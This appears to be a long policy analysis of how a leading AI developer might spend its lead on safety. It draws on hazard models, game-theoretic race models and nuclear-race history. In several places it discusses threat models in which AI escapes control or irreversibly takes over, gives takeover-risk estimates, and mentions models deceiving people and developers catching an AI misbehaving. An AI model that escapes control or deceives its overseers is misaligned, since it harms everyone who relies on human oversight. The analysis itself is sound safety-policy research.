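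That is a loss of three to six days at Alexander's own exchange rate. Gan's square-root rule gives a similar answer, since 2% less computing power makes research 1% slower, which loses about four days a year. Nobody can measure a lead to within a few days, so the argument is convincing for these particular rules.

Alexander also considered whether he might be wrong by a factor of ten. One 10% increase in training costs would reduce the advantage to 9.1-fold, a loss of two weeks to a month. He accepted that ten such increases might decide a close race. Added together, they would double the cost of training, a loss of about four to seven months. That is roughly the whole American lead in models, even though the United States would still have five times the computing power.

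The argument is weaker if safety measures mainly cause delay, because a company that can pay a higher bill and buy more chips still can't recover lost time. A three-month evaluation that holds up all other work would not change the tenfold ratio, but it would use between a third and three-quarters of a four-to-nine-month lead. Whether a company can keep training while it complies therefore matters more than whether a rule costs 1% or 2%.

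A 2% cost sets each company back by the same amount however the American advantage is divided, but dividing it lowers the cost each company can bear and still stay ahead. Suppose five American companies share the tenfold advantage equally, and China puts all its chips into one project. Each American company then has twice as much computing power as the Chinese project. If safety rules double the companies' costs, the United States is still five times ahead, but no single company is ahead of the Chinese project. If only one of the five bears the cost, it falls behind the other four, though only by days if the cost is 2%. A law that covers all five prevents this.

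Alexander adds that safety rules could even lengthen the American lead. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. He also compares the delay from safety measures with the effect of selling advanced chips to China. The Institute for Progress calculated that these sales could shrink a tenfold to thirtyfold advantage to about twofold. At Alexander's exchange rate, going from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Anyone who objects to a few days' delay for safety should therefore object far more to the chip sales, though the comparison doesn't reduce the delay that a safety measure causes.

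### State hazard and step hazard

Slowing down doesn't automatically make a leader safer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) credits Bostrom with dividing the danger into two parts. State hazard is the risk per month of having a system of a given capability, because the system can act against its developer's intentions for as long as it runs. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows.

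Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines them in a formula for the total hazard per month:

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, v is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. More knowledge lowers both hazards by the same proportion. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

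Suppose Alder's next advance carries a step hazard of 0.12 however long it takes, and the state hazard is 0.01 a month. At full speed the advance takes six months, so the total hazard is 0.18, or a 16% chance of catastrophe. At half speed it takes 12 months, and the total is 0.24, or 21%, because Alder spends six more months with a risky system. Going slowly is safer only if the extra safety research removes more than a quarter of that 0.24.

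A full pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues, and the steps are still ahead when the pause ends. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it mostly postpones the danger.

### How much risk could a pause remove?

In an example from the AI Futures Project, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it, the chance falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The numbers are "for the sake of example", and the group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is and how fast a takeoff would be. Even the better outcome would mean accepting roughly a 1% risk of takeover per company per month. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

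Gan's simulations of two countries give a larger reduction. If both race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and does safety research instead, the chance is 29%. Gan took the most important inputs from the AI Futures Project's example, so these results are not independent support for it.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
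|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk at full speed, leader only | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk with pacing, leader only | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Follower's lag and catch-up time | 6 and 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimates |
| State hazard's share of the total | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Share of hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three-quarters | Gan's assumption |
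| Follower's rate of safety learning | Half the leader's | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | Calculated from the 75% and 40% |

The last input determines how much a pause helps. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would produce the AI Futures Project's 40%, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to get that result. The 29% is therefore not evidence of whether safety research works, because the calculation assumes that it does. The 29% is lower than the 40% because the leader in Gan's model also moves its research chips to safety during the pause, which makes it learn about twice as fast. The leader also restarts with more chips, so it spends less time at the most dangerous levels.

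The result also depends heavily on what happens after the leader finishes. Gan's main case assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches AI that beats top human experts, perhaps because that country uses it to protect everyone. If the follower instead keeps going until it finishes too, the leader's 12-month pause only reduces the total risk from 99% to 94%, because a catastrophe that starts with the follower can still harm the leader.

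Sharing the safety work would help a lot in that case. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk when the leader pauses is 47%. But Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because developers who care about their own survival may still accept large risks to everyone else, and safer methods can encourage them to gamble. Gan's model excludes this possibility because its follower races at the same speed whatever safety methods it has.

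Many leaders would also have less than 12 months to spare. We can use Gan's equations to estimate the value of a shorter pause if we leave out the follower, start from the same 75% risk, and assume that the leader then follows the path it would have taken without the pause. If Alder spent its four months of slack on safety at the start of a takeoff, the risk would fall to 63% with its usual safety effort, or 49% if it also moved its research chips to safety. A full year of safety work with those chips would reduce the risk to 15%. Each month removes a fraction of the remaining hazard, so even a short pause is worthwhile on these assumptions.

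A leader can also take the chips for safety from its customers and keep its research going at full speed. In Gan's paper on allocation, this reduces the leader's risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The model ignores the revenue the leader would lose, which might leave it with fewer chips later. There may also be few chips to take from customers. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading developer, which show that it spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, a company like that does better to take the chips from capability research.

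Other people start from a much lower risk. Gan mentions a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, taking chips from customers reduces it to 14%, a drop of 11 points instead of 24. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. All these figures are judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

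### Should a leader spend its lead early or late?

In the first month of a takeoff, a leader at full speed covers 1.3% of the distance from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts, according to Gan's equations. In the last month, it covers 25%. The same one-month pause therefore gives up about 19 times as much capability at the end as at the start.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best time to slow down is in the late months, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment and with governing AI. The group criticises its own proposal for fixed shares of computing power because most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive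 anyone to a significant degree. He compares trying to learn about alignment from them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

Gan's paper on risk ceilings argues for pausing early in the takeoff. The value of a month's pause is the knowledge it adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the state hazard of waiting. At the beginning, nearly all the hazard is ahead and the system is fairly harmless, so the benefit of pausing is large and the added risk is small. Later, the system is dangerous while the leader waits, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. With ordinary safety research, the value of another month turns negative about two months before the end of the takeoff.

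This probably overstates the danger of a late pause, because Gan's leader keeps running its latest model throughout. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer that catches its AI misbehaving can withdraw that AI until the problem is solved. If the leader went back to an older model while it worked on a solution, waiting would be much less dangerous.

Gan also tested the main argument for waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, a 12-month pause still works best at the start. If half of what researchers learn about early systems also stops being useful for later ones, the best starting date moves to about month nine. Even then, waiting only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%. But in the same model, capability research becomes ten times as productive for a given amount of computing power. If AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps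 capability researchers, the case for waiting is stronger than this test suggests.

The follower is a better reason not to leave the whole slowdown until late. In Gan's simulations of two countries, a limit on the leader's monthly risk slows it down mostly near the end. The leader's own risk falls from 75% to 65%. But the follower draws close while capability is at its highest, so there are two very dangerous programmes instead of one, and the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. If the leader instead puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety throughout the takeoff, the global risk is 41%. The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on risk, at least in principle, and regards fixed shares as a cruder tool. Gan's results suggest that fixed shares could be the better choice for a country whose rival keeps racing.

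The risk of theft is another reason for a leader not to save its whole lead for the last stage. A follower may steal the leader's best model before then, leaving no lead to spend.

There are also political reasons to start early. The AI Futures Project worries that a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the agreed level after it has passed more dangerous ones. Early practice would also make later rules work better. But slowing down before AI can automate coding mostly lengthens the period before the takeoff, which may not be the dangerous period. It could also use up lead that the country will want later. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good now, but they all support a moderate trial.

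It is also unclear how far a leader should go before it stops. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses a plan in which the leader spends some of its lead on safety. The leader could stop when developers might be unable to control anything smarter, or continue until AI is capable enough for people to hand the safety work over to it. The second option risks losing control on the way. The roadmap still favours accepting some of that risk, because the leader then has more time to make sure that the handover is safe.

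Gan and the AI Futures Project prefer different rules but largely agree on timing. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the point where AI fully automates coding, and in Gan's main case that is also the best moment to pause. But Gan's model begins at that point, so we can't use it to judge whether starting earlier would be better. For a leader with a rival close behind, the evidence favours spending much of its slack around then and keeping some for problems that only appear in stronger systems.

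### What if the extra time achieves little?

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The United States could probably stop alone for only seven and a half to nine months, so his estimate fits a coordinated slowdown better than one that relies only on the American lead. It also depends on researchers being able to use the time to make systems safer.

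Slowing down may raise the risk of a catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan simulated a takeoff under that assumption. Fixing the shares of computing power made the takeoff last a year longer and raised the chance of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the leader spent more months with dangerous systems. Making researchers use older AI models raised it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay came late in the takeoff.

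A 12-month pause at the start still reduces the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything from it, because chips accumulate during the pause and the leader later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that step hazard is the same however quickly the leader takes the step. If very fast progress is more dangerous in itself, as many people fear, the stockpile of unused chips could make the pause harmful.

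More computing power won't necessarily make slow safety research much faster. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated chips and that the other half has diminishing returns to computing power. Under these assumptions, moving every chip to safety gives safety research 20 times as much computing power but produces only 2.7 times as much learning.

How much researchers can achieve with an extra year also depends on the target. Gan considers limiting the combined hazard of three American companies to about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard alone would be 57 times too high, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes just over 17. An 18-month takeoff plus a year of delay gives them 30 months, though they also have to build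 the system in that time. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, they need at least 34 months, so no schedule can meet both the limit and the deadline.

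## What do models of races predict a leader will do?

A leader with slack may not use it. A company that could give up four months for safety might prefer four months of extra profit, or might expect its rivals to be reckless whatever it does. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have modelled this choice with game theory. Their results differ even on whether a longer lead makes a leader more careful, largely because their models are built on different assumptions about what the leader gains from speed.

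### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

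Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and Alder is ahead by Δ (delta). If Alder chooses a safety level s, Birch can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting Alder win is worth s × (1 − e). Birch therefore lets Alder win as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Alder wants the safest AI that still wins, so its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

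For example, let Alder's capability be 0.9, Birch's 0.6 and enmity 0.6. The gap is 0.3, so Alder's safety level is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, and its score is 0.4. Birch could match that score with a safety level of 20%. It would win if it went slightly lower, but winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting Alder win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.2, so Birch has no reason to go lower, and Alder wins with a 50% chance of disaster.

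Alder's safety level is higher than the size of its lead because Birch is taking precautions too. At maximum enmity, Birch would take no precautions, and Alder could choose a safety level of only 0.3, equal to its lead. If enmity were 0.3 or less, Alder could choose full safety.

The derivation gives the same formula as the paper, Δ/e. But any safety level from Δ to Δ/e can be an equilibrium, because a follower that is going to lose anyway is indifferent to its own safety level. The top of the range, Δ/e, is still the most reasonable choice. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), adds luck to the race and gets Δ/e as the luck shrinks to zero.

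Safety can also improve without a longer lead if losing becomes less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers developers who promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If Alder and Birch both pledge half, and value those causes as much as their own profits, enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises Alder's safety level from 50% to 100%. If they instead regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, Alder's safety level rises only to 80%.

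### Level rivals and public leads

Taken literally, the formula predicts that evenly matched developers take no precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November 2026, yet both take some. One explanation is that a tiny advantage doesn't guarantee a win in a real race. In the version of the model with luck, suppose Alder and Birch are exactly level, enmity is 0.6, and an advantage of 0.1 in score gives a 73% chance of winning. Each then chooses a safety level of 33%. In the published article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is more likely to determine the winner.

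Telling everyone how large the lead is can also make a race more dangerous, because teams that find out they are close cut corners on safety to win. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. According to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. With five teams that all know every team's capability, the risk is 67%.

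Emery-Xu and colleagues note that teams may also learn they are far apart and compete less as a result. In one example from the draft, full information is more dangerous than private information only if a score advantage of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning. Better measurements of the lead could therefore make a race safer when its outcome is uncertain, but more dangerous when a small advantage strongly affects who wins.

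### If safety costs a share of speed

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, so full safety costs a strong team as much as a weak one. That suits a measure like an evaluation of fixed length, if the lead is in months. Other measures, such as moving chips out of capability research, slow a developer by some proportion. If Alder is r times as fast as Birch and gives up a share s of its speed, it is still at least as fast as long as

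r × (1 − s) ≥ 1

This allows a leader that is r times as fast as its rival to give up a share 1 − 1/r of its speed for safety. That share is half for a leader twice as fast and about 9% for one 1.1 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that Birch spends nothing on safety. If Birch instead weighs winning against disaster as before, and the safety share is also the chance that the AI is safe, Alder can afford

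(r − 1)/(r − 1 + e)

At maximum enmity this is again 1 − 1/r. With a ratio of 1.5 and enmity of 0.6, it is 45%.

The two kinds of cost give quite different results as both sides grow. This table assumes maximum enmity, and its last column uses capability as a measure of speed.

| Alder and Birch | Gap | Ratio | Alder's safety if the cost is fixed | Alder's safety if the cost is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
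| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 30% | 33% |
| 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 30% | 20% |

Doubling both sides' capabilities doubles Alder's safety if each unit of safety takes a fixed amount off Alder's capability, but doesn't change it if each unit takes off a fixed share. If the gap between their capabilities stays the same while the ratio shrinks, only the fixed-share version becomes more dangerous. Full safety is also impossible in that version, however large the ratio, because Alder would have to stop making progress.

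### Racing or pacing

In these models, a developer's only benefit from speed is a better chance of winning. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two companies that earn profits throughout the race and can change speed at any time. The paper measures a company's capability in years of full-speed development, so a year at half speed adds half a year.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the companies' full speed. The more capable company poses no danger while it is at or below the threshold. Above it, the company creates a hazard of a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and this hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold. If the company stops, the hazard remains until the threshold catches up.

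In this model, the gap equals the catch-up time. If the leader is six months of full-speed progress ahead and stops, a follower at full speed catches up in six months. The calendar lead is also six months if the leader made that progress at full speed, but a year if it worked at half speed. A capability ratio has no meaning here, because adding the same amount to both developers' capabilities and to the threshold doesn't change anyone's decision.

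Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, companies that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are above it, they stop until it reaches them, unless they are so far above that waiting isn't worthwhile. A company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses how far above the threshold to go before it waits.

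Which profile can last depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Each company's profits grow (1 − g)(α − β) faster when both race than when both pace. If the hazard above the threshold is constant and smaller than this difference, each company does better by racing, and pacing collapses.

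A company that paces while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than before because the rival's progress hurts it whether it races or paces. If the hazard is larger than this, even a company whose rival always races does better by pacing for a while, so the racing profile cannot last. If the hazard is between the two limits, either profile can last.

The table below shows the three regions for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, with time measured in years. The last column is for a leader that has just reached the threshold and whose follower is racing to catch up.

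| Hazard above the threshold | Profile that can last | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 a year | Racing | Keeps racing |
| 0.5 to 1 a year | Either | Under the pacing profile, slows if its lead is short |
| Above 1 a year | Pacing | Slows, however long its lead |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh substitute the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same limits apply. They find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience favour pacing.

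In the middle region, both companies would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced, which is enough to keep the race going.

A longer lead can also make the leader less careful, contrary to the earlier prediction. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 a year and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3 a year, the very high rate used in the same example. The model's equations then imply that the leader slows if it is less than about three and a half months ahead, and otherwise keeps racing. Alder would slow with a three-month lead but not with its six-month lead, because slowing lets Birch catch up, and Alder loses more profit from this when its lead is longer.

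This is probably closer to the position of AI companies, which earn money from every release. A government that cares only about who reaches a final milestone first is more like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Pacing depends on each company noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see each other's models only at deployment, after a fixed delay of L. A company that secretly races for that long gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. With a six-month delay and g at one half, the lead is three months of full-speed progress, and the cheater keeps it if both companies race from then on.

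With the same illustrative numbers, pacing can last only if the delay is at most about seven months when the hazard is 0.9, or about one month when it is 0.6. At hazards above 1, pacing can last however long the delay is, because the danger is enough to deter cheating. Delays of this size matter, because Anthropic had its first Mythos model for about three months before it released a preview.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal models. If developers can adjust their speed every month, seeing each other's progress lets them punish a rival that stops pacing, which gives the rival a reason to keep pacing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that information can make races more dangerous, because that finding comes from a model in which teams choose their safety level once and can't respond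 to anything they see later.

### When the follower takes the risks

A lead can also be dangerous because of how it affects the follower. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that advance by chance through three levels of knowledge. At any time, a country can wait, deploy the strongest technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deployment is completely safe only at the third level.

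Catching up is therefore uncertain. Suppose the leader is at level two, the follower is at level one, and each has a 25% chance of moving up in any period. If both wait, the follower has a 43% chance of reaching level two while the leader is still there. The leader's head start is an average, so it could disappear in the first period.

If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is unlikely to win, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up. But a follower that hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with what it already knows will gamble, and the risk then falls if it catches up. The leader may also deploy early, to win before the follower causes a disaster. A longer lead makes such a race safer only if the follower is left with no real hope of winning.

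Safety research can backfire in this model too. In one example with low enmity, both countries always deploy their strongest technology if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, they wait until the follower catches up and then deploy the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This matters to a leader that plans to use its lead to do safety research and share the results. The comparison assumes that the countries settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, which real rivals may not manage.

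Models of patent races predict when a follower will give up. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are competing for a $120 million prize that only the first to finish receives. Each has to spend $10 million a month on research, and Alder needs nine more months while Birch needs ten. If both continue, Alder makes a $30 million profit, while Birch spends $90 million and gets nothing. Birch should therefore stop now, although it is only a month behind. Alder can then slow down, as long as it would notice Birch starting again and could still beat it.

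A small lead makes the follower give up only if research is expensive, second place is worth little, and the follower can't jump ahead by luck or in secret. AI research is expensive, but the other two conditions don't hold. Moonshot had customers for Kimi K3 even though better models existed, and a discovery could have put the company ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost, so a follower saves no money by giving up. A leader in AI therefore shouldn't count on a small lead to end the race.

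### Is fear of disaster enough?

A country might also pause because it fears a disaster more than it wants to win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. If a country races and wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control. They measure the harm from that disaster, C, relative to the benefit of a safe win, which they set to 1. Each country's chance of winning depends on the capability gap divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed.

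The table shows the smallest C at which each country pauses under the model's formulas, assuming the winner takes everything and the uncertainty is 0.1. With these assumptions, a gap of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.

| Decision | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower does | 1.6 | 0 |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
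| Follower pauses if the leader does | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If C is 4, evenly matched countries could either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. With a gap of 0.2, both pause. If C is only 2, with the same gap, the leader pauses and the follower races, though the leader would still have a 62% chance of winning.

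Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster does not deter countries from racing, however terrible the disaster would be. In Tan's model, a country suffers the disaster equally whether it comes first or second, so the disaster does not affect its choice to hurry or wait. Countries act on their fear of coming second, and deploy AI even when they expect the result to be bad. Tan says that an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable, describes countries before a race has started, and that once it is under way, each has to assume that the other is accelerating.

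The models disagree about whether a pause makes a disaster less likely. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does, because the country that paused may still win and would then build a safe system. Tan assumes that the danger is the same whatever the second country does. This is reasonable for evenly matched rivals that are about to deploy, but less convincing for a leader that would probably still finish first after a pause, because its own choices then determine most of the risk. Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters and sharing the prize, and neither remedy depends on anyone being ahead.

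### Three companies in one country

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three equally matched American companies. A disaster at any of them ruins all three, but one will win a commercial prize. Each company's chance of winning depends only on how many months before or after its rivals it arrives. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

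Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. A reduction of 0.0025 is enough if the three companies decide together, but a company deciding alone requires 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from companies competing for the prize, and the rest comes from each company counting only its own third of the hazard.

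| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The racing row repeats the AI Futures Project's example and isn't a prediction, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit that example. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a company alone demands only about seven times as much as the three together, and the contest explains less of the danger.

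If one of the three companies slows alone to the pace they would choose together, the risk falls by only about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. The other two companies cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect if companies can choose their own speed. When every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, each puts 75% into capability research instead of 50%. The requirement still lowers the risk to 54%, but adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow development. The accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

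The companies in Gan's model start level, but its equations also apply when one has a lead. Arriving a month earlier raises the expected value of a company's stake by about 2.5% if it is level with its two rivals, and by 2.1% if it is already a year ahead. A longer lead weakens the reason to hurry, but even a year's lead, which no American company has had recently, weakens it only slightly.

### Do the predictions survive a change of unit?

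A model can predict the right direction and still mislead if its user measures the lead in the wrong unit. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each extra month above the safety threshold adds no more hazard than the month before. That may be reasonable while progress is steady, but in a takeoff the same gap in months could be far more dangerous.

The predictions below that depend on a lead in months also apply to a lead measured as a ratio, as long as growth is exponential. The last column covers cases where growth isn't exponential or capability is measured differently.

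| Model | Unit of the lead | Prediction for a larger lead | Does it survive another unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Gap, on the same scale as safety | Leader is more careful | The direction does. The amount doesn't, because with proportional costs only the ratio matters. |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Gap, with luck | Rivals compete less if they know they are far apart | The direction does, but how far apart they must be depends on the scale. |
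| Fudenberg and Koh | Months of full-speed progress | Leader may be less willing to slow at a middling hazard | Not reliably in a takeoff, when a month adds more capability and perhaps more danger. |
| Stafford and colleagues | Levels of knowledge | Risk rises or falls, depending on how desperate and capable the follower is | Yes, if the new unit leaves the levels and the chances of moving up unchanged. |
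| Roussel and colleagues | Gap divided by uncertainty | Leader is readier to pause, follower less ready | The direction does. If both sides double, the gap grows but the ratio doesn't, so the thresholds change only under the gap. |
| Tan | None, since both sides face the same payoffs | None | Not applicable |
| Gan | Months between arrival dates | Leader has slightly less reason to hurry | Not in a takeoff, when the same ratio is worth fewer months. |
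| Patent races | Remaining time and cost | Follower may give up, even if it is only just behind | Yes, if the order of finishing and the costs stay the same. |

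## What happened to leads in earlier technology races?

No leader in AI has yet stopped long enough to test these predictions. The closest substitute is the record of earlier races, mostly between countries and mostly for weapons, for which historians have the dates and often the quantities. Leaders in those races seldom gave up any of their lead on purpose, but they argued about doing so in terms very close to today's.

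### Four years of monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, so the calendar lead was four years and six weeks. Physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that when the war ended, most American atomic scientists predicted the Soviet Union would need four or five years. Most officials had forgotten this estimate or never heard it, and the Soviet test astonished them.

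Spies shortened the American lead over the Soviet Union in building an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often put the time saved at one or two years, so the four-year lead might otherwise have been five or six. Even with this information, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors.

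In 1946 the United States tried to use its nuclear monopoly to establish international control of atomic energy. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which York traces to ideas from the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer and I. I. Rabi. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks had stalled by 1948. This is the closest historical case to Bostrom's suggestion that a front-runner might use its time to achieve global coordination, and the four years of US monopoly weren't enough to achieve it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) similarly says of American technology policy in general that the United States may be able to extend a monopoly but not indefinitely, and that buying time too often becomes an end in itself.

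### Counting warheads

For warheads, we can calculate all three measures of the lead. The American figures below are official and come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* for the years to 1961 and from the Department of Energy (2017) after that. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

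| End of | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | Gap | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 169 | About 4 years |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 | 2,222 | 5.8 years |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 | 17,033 | 6.2 years |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5.1 | 25,010 | 7.7 years |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 | 14,365 | 11.1 years |
| 1977 | 25,542 | 23,044 | 1.1 | 2,498 | 15.8 years |

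Between 1949 and 1965, the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 170 to about five, while the gap in warheads grew almost 150-fold and the American lead in years nearly doubled. Hardly anyone could have made this comparison at the time. According to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), the American government released its early totals only in 1993 and most of the later ones in 2010.

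After 1965 the gap shrank too, but the calendar lead kept growing until the Soviet Union went ahead in 1978, with 25,393 warheads to 24,418. The calendar lead grew because the United States had built most of its arsenal in a few years around 1960 and then stopped adding to it. The Soviet Union gained 17,000 warheads between 1965 and 1977, but the year the United States had owned the same number moved only from 1958 to 1962. Time a leader spends paused therefore inflates its calendar lead, and the leader has to leave those months out, as in the earlier calculations for Alder.

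The same figures give a rare example of catch-up time. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads. The Soviet Union then had 8,339, a number the United States had passed in early 1959. The calendar lead was nearly nine years, but the Soviet Union took about thirteen and a half years to reach 31,255. The difference came from building speed and had little to do with copying. The United States had added more than 11,000 warheads in 1959 and 1960 alone, and the Soviet Union never kept up that pace for long.

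These results depend far more on what we count than on whose Soviet estimates we use. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* gives 6,144 Soviet warheads for 1965 and 19,235 for 1975, both within 1% of the other set of estimates. From 1960 to 1961, however, the number of American warheads grew by 19% while their total explosive power fell by 47%, as the country replaced very large bombs with smaller ones.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

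The Soviet atomic test of 1949 set off a secret argument in Washington about how to respond. The most ambitious proposal was to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", in which an atomic bomb ignites a much larger fusion explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer for advice. It then told the president, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not settle the question itself.

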